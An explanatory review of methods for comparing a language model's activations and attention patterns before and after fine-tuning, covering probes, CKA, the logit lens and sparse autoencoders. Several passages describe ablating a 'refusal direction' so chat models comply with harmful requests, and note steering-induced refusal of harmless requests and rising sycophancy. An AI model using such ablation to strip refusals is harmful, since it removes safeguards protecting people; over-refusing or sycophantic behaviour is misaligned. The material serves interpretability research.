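# Checking whether fine-tuning changes a language model's internal representations, using activation probes and attention patterns

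## Fine-tuning, activations and what "a changed representation" can mean

Fine-tuning means training an existing neural network further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. Developers of language models first train a base model to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus, then fine-tune it to follow instructions, decline dangerous requests, write code or reason at length. Comparing the base and fine-tuned models' answers to the same question shows how behaviour changed, but it is harder to establish what changed inside the network. For example, if a model starts declining to explain how to make explosives, it may have learned to distinguish such requests from others, or the base model may already have distinguished them and fine-tuning changed only the response.

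To tell these cases apart, researchers run both models on the same text and compare the intermediate numbers each one computes. They look for representations, which are patterns in these numbers that stand for some property of the text, such as its language, whether it is true, or how harmful it could be.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3-8B. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), and each block computes an update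 and adds it to the vector it received. Leaving out some rescaling, the arithmetic of one layer is:

x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The residual stream is a running sum. At any layer, it equals the original token vector plus everything the blocks so far have added, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation, or hidden state.

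Attention heads are the only parts of the model that carry information from one token position to another. Each attention block contains many heads working in parallel. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and every earlier one, and the weights sum to one. The head then mixes the activations at those positions in proportion to the weights, transforms the mixture with its own matrices and adds the result to the residual stream. The full table of weights is the head's attention pattern. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) separates the matrices that set the weights from those that determine what the head copies, so fine-tuning can change what a head carries without changing its pattern. A head's pattern can also change while its own matrices stay fixed, because the activations reaching it have changed.

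An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the activation by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies by another matrix. Models seem to do much of their factual recall in these blocks. After the last layer, an output head, the unembedding matrix, converts the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a normalising step turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks one token, appends it to the text and runs again.

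### What fine-tuning does to the weights

A network's weights are the entries of all these matrices. They stay the same for every input, while the activations are computed anew for each one. Fine-tuning directly changes only the weights, turning a matrix W₀ into W₀ + ΔW. The activations change as a result, and because every layer works on the sum of what came before, an edit in layer 3 can alter the activations in every later layer.

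Full fine-tuning lets every entry of ΔW vary freely. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes W₀ and builds the update from two thin matrices, ΔW = (α/r)BA, where the rank r is small and α sets the scale. For an m × n matrix, this cuts the number of trained values from mn to r(m + n). With m = n = 4,096 and r = 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 values instead of 16.8 million. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reviews the hypothesis behind the method, that the updates fine-tuning needs have low rank.

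LoRA and full fine-tuning can reach the same accuracy while changing a model's weights differently. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the main axes along which weight matrices stretch their input (their singular vectors) before and after training. In LLaMA2-7B, LoRA at ranks up to 256 added strong new axes that resembled none of the original ones, which full fine-tuning almost never did. When the researchers shrank these "intruder dimensions" after training, the model got noticeably better at predicting ordinary text and lost little performance on the new task. Yet the LoRA models usually lost less of their earlier abilities than the fully fine-tuned ones, so a more conspicuous change in the weights often accompanied a smaller change in general behaviour.

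Methods also differ in the signal that drives the update. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of each successive token in example answers. Reinforcement learning scores answers the model writes itself and raises the probability of those that score well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard pipeline as one in which the score comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. For mathematics and code, an automatic check can replace the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse answers, without the scoring step.

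Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. In the usual form, as *Order-Only On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains, the student learns the exact probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) shows that supervised fine-tuning on text written by a teacher is also distillation, with the student learning from one sampled token instead of the full set of probabilities.

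Released assistants have often gone through several of these stages, and a behaviour can arise at any of them. The open models Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, for example, underwent SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo-3-7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled at the DPO stage. Comparing the first model with the last would combine the effects of all three stages, so the appropriate "base model" for studying one stage is the checkpoint from which that stage started.

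The amount that fine-tuning changes a model's weights does not show how much it changes the model's internal representations. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning (in which they include DPO) left 68.5 to 96 per cent of the weights in released models unchanged, against 6 to 15 per cent for SFT. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a stricter test of equality and found 36 to 92 per cent for reinforcement learning and mostly 0.6 to 19 per cent for SFT. Much of this gap comes from rounding, because models usually store weights in a 16-bit format that cannot register a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found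 that at each step of reinforcement learning about 99 per cent of weights receive a non-zero gradient, yet about 99 per cent of the rounded values do not change. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity vanished. They also found that reinforcement learning rotates the main axes of the weight matrices less than SFT does, which rounding does not explain. That is a reason to expect gentler internal changes from reinforcement learning, but a small change to the right matrix can alter much of the model's computation, so the activations still need to be measured.

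### Probes, patching, steering and ablation

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. To build one for harmful requests, the researcher runs the model on a few hundred requests labeled "harmful" or "harmless", records the activation at one layer for each, and fits a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates that separates the two groups. If the probe sorts new requests correctly, the activations at that layer contain information about harmfulness in an easily readable form. Barez and colleagues warn that later layers may never use the information a probe finds, and that the probe may have learned to detect something merely correlated with the label, such as how common the words are.

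Three kinds of intervention go further by altering activations and observing the output. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Lincroft and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into the same place changes the answer to "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the landmarks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of copying matters. Copying from a run that shows the behaviour into a run without it tests whether the activation is sufficient for the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary.

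Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations, while ablation removes their component along a chosen direction. If r is a unit vector in that direction, ablation changes an activation x to x − (r·x)r, which has no component along r and is otherwise the same. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used both methods in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They took a model's mean activation on 128 harmful instructions and subtracted its mean activation on 128 harmless ones. In 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, ablating a direction found this way made the model comply with most harmful requests. Adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga because it said yoga could be dangerous.

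Interventions can also be misleading. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over when another head fails, so ablating a component can leave the output nearly unchanged even if the model normally relies on that component. A steering vector may also change behaviour through a mechanism that the model does not normally use.

### Information, encoding and use

"Fine-tuning changed the representation of harmfulness" can mean that the information available at a layer changed, that the same information now lies along a different direction, or that the model now uses that information differently. A model trained to refuse could show any one of these changes without the others.

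The text of a request already contains all the information there is about it, so a claim that fine-tuning adds information to the representation has to be about what a simple classifier, such as a linear probe, can extract at a given layer. The base model can already tell harmful requests from harmless ones to some degree. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, before any safety training, refused 21 per cent of harmful prompts and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Refusal also involves two easily confused properties, that the request is harmful and that the answer will be a refusal. *HARC* (2026) extracts a separate direction for each and finds that in the chat version of the same model they diverge most in the late layers. Fine-tuning could therefore make the coming refusal much easier to extract while leaving harmfulness as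 easy to extract as before.

Such changes come in degrees. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) fitted probes to identify who did what to whom in a sentence. The probes scored 10 to 26 per cent on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100, on models that had not been trained for the task. The paper concludes that pre-training had already encoded this structure. The scores support the weaker claim that some of it was present in a form a linear probe could detect.

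Encoding means where in the activations the information lies. For example, if activations had just two numbers, the base model might put harmful requests at (1, 0) and harmless ones at (−1, 0), while the fine-tuned model put them at (0, 1) and (0, −1). A refitted probe, trained afresh on the fine-tuned model, would separate them perfectly, as the original probe did in the base model. A transferred probe, carried over unchanged from the base model, could only guess, because it uses only the first coordinate, which is now always zero. If the later layers had changed to match, the model's answers would be the same as before.

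Real models show partial versions of this. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found that fine-tuning safety-trained models on harmful coding data rotated their harmfulness directions by 54.4 degrees on average. Du and colleagues found that the direction separating true from false statements hardly changed between base and fine-tuned models, while the refusal directions had very low similarity. But they chose each model's refusal direction by searching all layers and token positions for the most effective one, so the two directions could come from different layers and look dissimilar for that reason alone.

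Interventions can test whether the model uses a direction. Du and colleagues counted how often three models refused 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, with and without an intervention. The models were the base model and two separate fine-tunes of it: an SFT model trained on the Tülu 3 data and Meta's Instruct model.

| Share of prompts refused (Du and colleagues) | Base | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
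| Harmful, no intervention | 21% | 99% | 98% |
| Harmful, model's own direction ablated | 17% | 79% | 1% |
| Harmful, base model's direction ablated | 17% | 99% | 95% |
| Harmless, no intervention | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmless, model's own direction added | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless, base model's direction added | 59% | 85% | 8% |

Adding or removing the base model's refusal direction has almost no effect on the Instruct model. The researchers conclude that refusal directions carry over poorly from base to fine-tuned models. The SFT results only partly support this conclusion. Adding the base direction makes the SFT model refuse 85 per cent of harmless prompts, but removing it leaves refusal of harmful prompts at 99 per cent. The base direction can therefore still trigger refusals in the SFT model, even though the model doesn't need it to refuse.

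Arditi and colleagues instead applied the chat model's direction to the base model and found that base activations already vary along it when requests are harmful. In their account, safety training repurposes an existing direction, which would change how the model uses it with little change in information or encoding. Both findings can be right, because harmful and harmless prompts differ in many ways and so many directions separate them. The direction that best provokes refusal in a base model need not be the one a chat model later relies on.

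Researchers interpret this evidence in three ways. Some think fine-tuning mostly reuses what pre-training built, so that a safety-trained model has attached a new response to a recognition of harm it already had. Others think fine-tuning moves representations or builds new ones. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026), for example, reports that distinct internal codes for different sentence transformations emerged in Llama-3-8B during LoRA training. Sceptics think readings of activations and attention cannot decide between these two views without causal tests, because how much a component changes is different from how much the output depends on it. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) measures the two separately.

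## How activations are compared before and after fine-tuning

To compare activations before and after fine-tuning, a researcher feeds the same texts to the base model and the fine-tuned model, and saves each model's activation for each text at one layer and token position. This produces two tables, with one row per text and one column per coordinate. Probes, angles and similarity scores are all ways of comparing these tables, but their results mean little unless matching rows come from the same text.

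### Keeping the inputs identical

The rows match only if both models process the same tokens. Assistants normally receive their input in a chat template, which uses special markers to show where the user's message begins and ends. Base models have had little or no training on these markers. If each model gets its usual format, the activations differ partly because the inputs differ. Using the template for both gives the base model unfamiliar input, while using bare text for both gives the assistant unfamiliar input.

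In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) gave the models prompts as bare text, without a chat template. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them to two descendants of each base model, one fine-tuned on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1 and the other the developer's own chat model. Each prompt produced the same tokens in the base model and both descendants, but the chat models ran outside their chat format, which Tsatsos lists as a limitation.

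A researcher can measure how much the text wrapped around a query affects activations by changing only that text and keeping the model fixed. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) does this with system prompts, the instructions developers place before a user's message, and compares one model's activations for the same query under different system prompts. If adding a template changes the activations about as much as fine-tuning does, a comparison that changes both at once is weak evidence of what fine-tuning did.

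Different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, can also misalign the activations being compared. If one model splits a word into two tokens and another splits it into three, every later position is off by one. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) had this problem when comparing a model's activations on clean and altered text. Where the alteration changed the tokens, the similarity scores reflected both the new tokens and any change in the representation. Averaging the activations over each word's tokens gives one vector per word, however the word is split. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) did this in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* for BERT, an older Google model that processes a whole sentence at once rather than left to right.

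The measured change also depends on the choice of texts. Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed BERT's activations much more on text resembling the fine-tuning data than on Wikipedia sentences, so a comparison that uses only general text can miss most of the change.

### Layers, token positions and repeated runs

To summarize a whole request, researchers usually use the activation at the last token, or an average over the last few, because activations at later tokens contain information from earlier ones. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens.

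Averaging activations over the entire prompt includes the first token, which in many models has very large values regardless of the text. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, during debugging, such averages had a similarity of about 1.000 for essentially any two words, including random pairs, so the first position was left out. Very short prompts can cause the same problem even when the average covers only the last few tokens. "How can I kill a person?" is about seven tokens long, so an average over the last eight would include the first.

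Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of layers unchanged, so layer 20 of the original model is compared with layer 20 of the fine-tuned model. A researcher who tries every layer and reports the one with the best test score will overstate how well the probe works on new data.

Tsatsos avoided this by choosing the layer without looking at the test prompts. He trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and a question about killing a person. He sorted the prompts into eight groups by type and held out one group at a time, using the other seven to choose the layer and train the probe, and the eighth to test it. Holding out whole groups prevents a probe from scoring well just because it was trained on close variants of the test prompts. The chosen layer ranged from 27 to 45 in Qwen2.5-14B, but fixing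 one layer per family gave much the same results.

Chance differences between runs limit how small a change a study can detect. Merchant and colleagues measured this variation in BERT using probes for grammar and meaning. The probes' F1 scores varied by about 0.5 points between training runs of the probe, 0.7 between fine-tuning runs from the same checkpoint and 1.0 between pre-training runs. After BERT was fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the score for parts of speech fell by 0.17 points, which is well within this variation. After fine-tuning for question answering, the score for who did what to whom fell by 2.9 points, which is probably a real change.

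Retraining a probe takes little compute. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, trained each selected probe five times from different starting values and reported the average and spread. Researchers often can't repeat the fine-tuning of released models, because developers usually publish only one result of each recipe. Tsatsos relied instead on agreement across four model families and on a second set of prompts. The eight XSTest rounds are a poor guide to uncertainty because any two share six of their seven training groups.

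### Two ways to build a probe

Logistic regression turns an activation x into a score, and the score into a probability:

score(x) = w·x + b

P(unsafe | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score(x)))

Training adjusts the weights w and offset b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because an activation may have 4,096 coordinates while the training set has only 450 prompts, so the probe could fit almost any labeling perfectly. Researchers usually standardise each coordinate first, subtracting its mean over the training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation, so that no coordinate dominates just because its values are large.

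A difference-of-means probe takes the average activation of each class and uses the line between them:

v = mean(x for unsafe prompts) − mean(x for safe prompts)

score(x) = v·x / |v|

Arditi and colleagues also found their refusal directions by taking the difference of means. Logistic regression can give less weight to coordinates that vary widely within each class, so it may separate the classes better. But its weights are harder to compare between models, because two such probes can differ even when the underlying directions agree. Tsatsos therefore measured rotation with the difference of means.

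Either kind of probe can be judged by its AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores above a random safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Refitted probes, transferred probes and angles

| Test | Procedure | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted probe | Train a new probe on the fine-tuned model's activations | Is the information there, in a form this kind of probe can extract? |
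| Transferred probe | Apply the base model's probe unchanged to the fine-tuned model | Is the information still encoded in much the same way? |
| Angle | Find the difference of means in each model and compare the two directions | How far has the direction turned? |

For a fair comparison, the base model's probe and the refitted probe need the same design and the same training examples. Zhou and Srikumar trained their probes from scratch on both models, using small neural networks that can also detect patterns a linear probe would miss. If the refitted probe scores lower, the property has become harder for that type of probe to extract, but the information may still be present in another form or at another layer.

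A probe transferred from the base model to the fine-tuned model has to keep the base model's standardisation as well as the probe's own weights. Its score is worth comparing with the same probe's score on the base model and with the score of a probe refitted on the fine-tuned model. For Qwen2.5-14B, Tsatsos's probe had an AUC of 0.899 on the base model and 0.926 when transferred to the chat model, while a refitted probe reached 0.951. The transferred probe therefore performed better on the chat model than on the base model, but it still missed some of the separation available in the chat model.

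AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same when all the scores shift. On a second set of prompts, Tsatsos's base probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless requests that sound dangerous. With the same cut-off, they flagged 38 to 68 per cent on the distilled models, although the AUC on this set changed by at most 0.042. Anyone using a transferred probe as a filter would need to reset the cut-off.

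The angle θ between the two models' directions comes from their cosine:

cos θ = v_base · v_tuned / (|v_base| |v_tuned|)

The directions from the base and fine-tuned models have to be in the same units to be compared. Tsatsos divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations. Without rescaling, a few very large coordinates dominated the cosine between the directions, which for one pair of models ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were held out. Using the same prompts in both models also helps, because any quirks of the sample then affect both directions. A correction for sampling noise, based on splitting the prompts into random halves, changed the cosines by no more than 0.03.

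The angle and the transferred probe can give different results because the probe's score depends only on the activation's component along w. Activations can change a lot in directions perpendicular to w without changing the score.

### What a 30-degree rotation costs

Simple geometry shows why even a sizeable rotation may do little harm to a probe. Suppose a probe's scores for safe and unsafe prompts form two bell curves of the same width σ, with centres d′σ apart. Subtracting a random safe score from a random unsafe one gives another bell curve, with mean d′σ and width σ√2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

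AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value. An AUC of 0.90 requires d′/√2 = 1.28, so d′ is about 1.81.

If fine-tuning turns the line between the class centres by 30 degrees and changes nothing else, cos 30° = 87 per cent of the separation still lies along the old probe's direction. If the classes have the same spread in every direction, their width along the old probe stays the same. The separation d′ therefore falls from 1.81 to 1.57, and the old probe's AUC becomes Φ(1.11), or about 0.87, while a refitted probe would still score 0.90.

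| Rotation | Separation kept by the old probe | AUC of the old probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0.90 |
| 30° | 87% | 0.87 |
| 45° | 71% | 0.82 |
| 60° | 50% | 0.74 |
| 90° | 0% | 0.50 |

Rotations in real models tend to fall in the upper half of this table. Tsatsos measured rotations of 17 to 35 degrees, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found cosines of 0.72 and 0.83 between base and post-trained Olmo models, which correspond to about 44 and 34 degrees.

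The calculation assumes bell-shaped classes, equal spread in both classes and in every direction, and an unchanged distance between their centres. Real activations spread more in some directions than in others. If the spread along the old direction also doubled, the same 30-degree rotation would leave the old probe with an AUC of only 0.71. The calculation can also underestimate how well a probe transfers. Tsatsos's transferred probes kept 88 to 98 per cent of the separation in the distilled models, compared with the 82 to 86 per cent predicted from the angles alone. Tsatsos treats the formula as a reference point, not a model of the data, which seems right.

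### Cosine similarity and very large coordinates

A probe can only detect changes in the property it was built for. When nobody knows which property changed, researchers turn to measures that need no labels. The simplest is the cosine similarity between the two models' activations, u and v, for the same text:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the activations before and after fine-tuning point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. It is calculated from the sum of the products of matching coordinates, so a few very large coordinates can determine the result.

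Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found coordinates with extremely large values in many models. In one hidden state of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. That model's extreme values always appeared in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, call such values pervasive and trace their appearance to a single input coordinate of one MLP block.

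One very large coordinate can dominate cosine similarity. Suppose two activations, one from each model, share a coordinate of 2,000 and have 4,095 others of size 0.2. The shared coordinate contributes 4,000,000 to the dot product, and the others together contribute at most 164. Even if all the others had the opposite sign in the second model, the cosine similarity would be 0.9999.

The model needs these large values to perform well, but they carry little information about the text. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, its average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69 to 37 per cent. Setting them to their averages instead left accuracy almost unchanged, so they behave like built-in constants.

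Other coordinates are oversized across many tokens. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that one to five coordinates often dominated cosine similarity in four older language models. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for 99 per cent or more of the average similarity between random words. The dominant coordinates were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions.

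Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising each coordinate before computing cosine similarity. *LastOPD* (2026), a study of distillation, repeated its similarity measurements after removing the largest 1 per cent of coordinates. In that study, two models of the same lineage shared 93 per cent of these coordinates, so a base model and its fine-tune could easily look alike because of these coordinates alone.

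A high cosine therefore needs support from other measurements. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos compared base models with versions trained only by reinforcement learning and found cosines of at least 0.9998. The base probe's AUC also changed by no more than 0.002, which makes it more likely that little had changed. Tsatsos left these models out of the main study because a model that has barely changed cannot be used to test whether a probe still works when representations change.

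### Comparing how the examples are arranged

Cosine similarity falls if fine-tuning rotates the whole activation space, even if every text keeps the same relation to every other text. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this problem by comparing those relations. Merchant and colleagues took 5,000 tokens and calculated the cosine similarity between every pair, once in the base model and once in the fine-tuned model. The RSA score was the correlation between the two resulting lists, each with about 12.5 million similarities. Because the method uses cosine similarities, very large coordinates can also distort it.

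Zhou and Srikumar measured the distance between the activation clusters for each pair of labels, before and after fine-tuning, and then correlated the two sets of distances. With ten labels, each set has 45 distances.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is now more common. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks. Let X and Y be the two tables of activations, after subtracting each column's mean. In its usual linear form,

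CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The top line has the same value as multiplying the dot product of each pair of texts in one model by the corresponding dot product in the other, and adding up the results. CKA thus compares relations between texts, as RSA does. It stays the same if either space rotates or grows uniformly.

In the earlier two-number example, where fine-tuning rotated every activation by 90 degrees, the cosine between the old and new activations is 0 but CKA is 1. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses cosine similarity and CKA together to distinguish a rotation from a change in the relations among texts.

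A more permissive measure could ignore any reversible linear change, including one that stretches some directions more than others. Kornblith and colleagues proved that when there are at least as many coordinates as examples, such a measure gives every representation the same score, which makes it useless.

CKA scores are also inflated when the sample is small. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an approximate formula for the score of two unrelated random tables. For N texts and two models with P coordinates each, it simplifies to P/(P + N + 1). With 4,096 coordinates, this chance score is about 0.95 for 200 texts, 0.45 for 5,000 and 0.04 for 100,000.

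*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) points out that REEF, a method for identifying which model another was derived from, uses 200 samples. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions than random numbers do, so their chance score is usually lower. Even so, a raw CKA of 0.95 from 200 texts is weak evidence of similarity.

A corrected version, debiased CKA, removes most of this inflation. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) shows that no estimator of CKA can be entirely unbiased, though a closely related distance does have an unbiased estimator. Published scores may also come from different versions of the formula. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) found that these versions give different results on the same data, so a CKA score is hard to interpret unless readers know which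 version produced it.

Researchers can also measure the chance level directly. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeatedly shuffle the rows of one table so that the texts no longer match, and recalculate the score each time. They count only similarity above a high threshold set by these shuffled scores. If a study reports the best match among many layers, they repeat that search on the shuffled data, because the best of 1,024 chance scores will be higher than a typical one.

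A fine-tuned model starts as a copy of the original, so their activations will easily be more similar than expected by chance. A more useful baseline is the similarity between two fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seed.

Low CKA scores also need careful interpretation. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* correctly calls a low score definitive evidence that the relations among examples have changed, but the change may come from a single outlier. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which moving one example far enough reduced the CKA of two otherwise identical representations to almost zero, while the classes stayed just as separable.

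### The logit lens

The logit lens converts an intermediate activation into a prediction of the next token. It applies the steps that the model normally performs only after its last layer:

LogitLens(h) = Normalise(h) W_U

Here h is the activation and W_U is the unembedding matrix. Applying the lens to every layer of both models shows where their predictions begin to differ. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* used it for question answering and translation, where a probe with a few fixed classes is unsuitable. At each layer, the study recorded the rank of the correct first token and averaged the reciprocals, so first place counted as 1 and fourth as 0.25.

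The logit lens assumes that intermediate layers encode predictions in the same way as the last layer, which is often false. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token. Their tuned lens corrects each layer with a learned matrix A and offset b, so the lens is applied to Ah + b instead of the hidden state h.

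Belrose and colleagues then tested whether corrections learned on one model worked on its fine-tune. They copied the corrections from LLaMA-13B to Vicuna-13B, a chat model built on it, and used Vicuna's own unembedding matrix. On chat data, the copied corrections did about as well as ones trained on Vicuna. On text resembling the pre-training data, their predictions were at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's own. This is a transferred-probe test covering the whole vocabulary, and it suggests that fine-tuning barely changed how the model encodes its upcoming predictions. It is less informative about properties that do not affect the next token.

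### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Each dᵢ is a direction, or feature, and fᵢ is its strength in this activation. Training the dictionary of features keeps most of the strengths at zero. Many features respond to a recognisable topic or pattern, so researchers can look for changes without deciding in advance what to label. They apply a dictionary trained on the base model to the fine-tuned model's activations, then check how well it reconstructs them and which features become active.

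Tsatsos summarises two such tests. Kissane and colleagues (2024) replaced a chat model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much of its ability to predict text the model kept. For Mistral-7B, the base model's dictionary preserved 98.85 per cent of that ability, while a dictionary trained on the chat model itself preserved 99.01 per cent. For the first version of Gemma 2B, the base model's dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

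Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that dictionaries trained on base models reconstructed chat activations 7 to 8 per cent worse across pairs of Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models. The base features remained relevant but activated in different patterns. The reconstruction score can therefore be good even if fine-tuning has changed when the model uses each feature.

A base model's dictionary has no entries for features that exist only in the fine-tuned model. Crosscoders address this by learning one dictionary from both models at once, so researchers can sort its features into those the models share and those specific to one model.

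## How attention patterns are compared, and how much they explain

Attention patterns are easier to compare than activations in one respect. Fine-tuning can rotate the activation space, so the same coordinate may mean different things in the original and fine-tuned models. But an attention weight always refers to a pair of tokens. For example, the weight a head puts on the third token while processing the eighth means the same thing before and after fine-tuning, so researchers can compare the two numbers directly, without a probe or labels. It is harder to tell how a difference between them affects the model's output.

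### From queries and keys to a row of weights

An attention head multiplies the activation at each position by three matrices, which gives a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. When the head processes token i, the weight it puts on token j is

α_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d) / Σ_l exp(q_i·k_l / √d)

where d is the number of coordinates in each query and key. The sum runs over every token available to the head, which in BERT is the whole input. Exponentials are always positive, and the bottom line adds up the top lines for every available token, so the weights for token i lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Each row of the attention pattern is therefore a probability distribution over tokens. The head's output is the average of the value vectors under that distribution:

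o_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

DeRose, Wang and Berger (2020), in *Attention Flows*, interpret the weight in row a and column b as how important token b is to token a. This is a natural reading of the first formula, but the second formula shows that the output also depends on the value vectors, which the attention pattern does not include.

### Three measures of change

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares a head's row p in the base model with the same row p′ in the fine-tuned model:

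KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ_j p_j ln(p_j / p′_j)

The divergence is zero when the rows match, and it is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* averages the divergence over all the rows of a text and then over all the texts, which gives one number per head.

KL divergence has no upper limit, so large values need careful interpretation. The same paper reports layer averages of roughly 7 to 10 nats for Llama-3.2-1B and 0 to 1 for Llama-2-7B. At 7 nats, the tokens that the base model's head attended to have kept about a thousandth of their former weight, on a weighted geometric average. At 10 nats, they have kept less than a ten-thousandth. In both cases these tokens would usually add little to the head's output, so the difference between 7 and 10 matters less than it seems. Jensen–Shannon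 divergence avoids this problem because it compares each model's attention row with the average of the two rows, which limits it to at most ln 2, or about 0.69. *Can BERT eat RuCoLA?* (2023) uses it to measure how fine-tuning changes attention.

Entropy describes how widely a single row spreads its weight:

H(p) = −Σ_j p_j ln p_j

Entropy is 0 when all the weight falls on one token and ln n when it is spread evenly across n tokens. Comparing entropies before and after fine-tuning shows whether a head has become more focused or more diffuse. But a head can switch from one token to another without changing its entropy, so *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues, 2020) also uses the earth mover's distance. This is the least work needed to turn one row into the other, where work is the amount of weight moved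 times the distance it travels. The table applies all three measures to a row that starts at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), counting distance in token positions.

| Row after fine-tuning | KL divergence | Entropy, before and after | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.21 | 0.80, 0.94 | 0.3 |
| (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | 0.63 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.5 |
| (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | 0.25 | 0.80, 1.05 | 0.6 |

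In the first row, the KL divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) = 0.39 − 0.18 + 0 = 0.21 nats. The second row swaps the first two weights, which leaves the entropy unchanged. The third row moves the same 0.3 of weight as the first, but by two positions instead of one, which doubles the earth mover's distance and barely affects the KL divergence.

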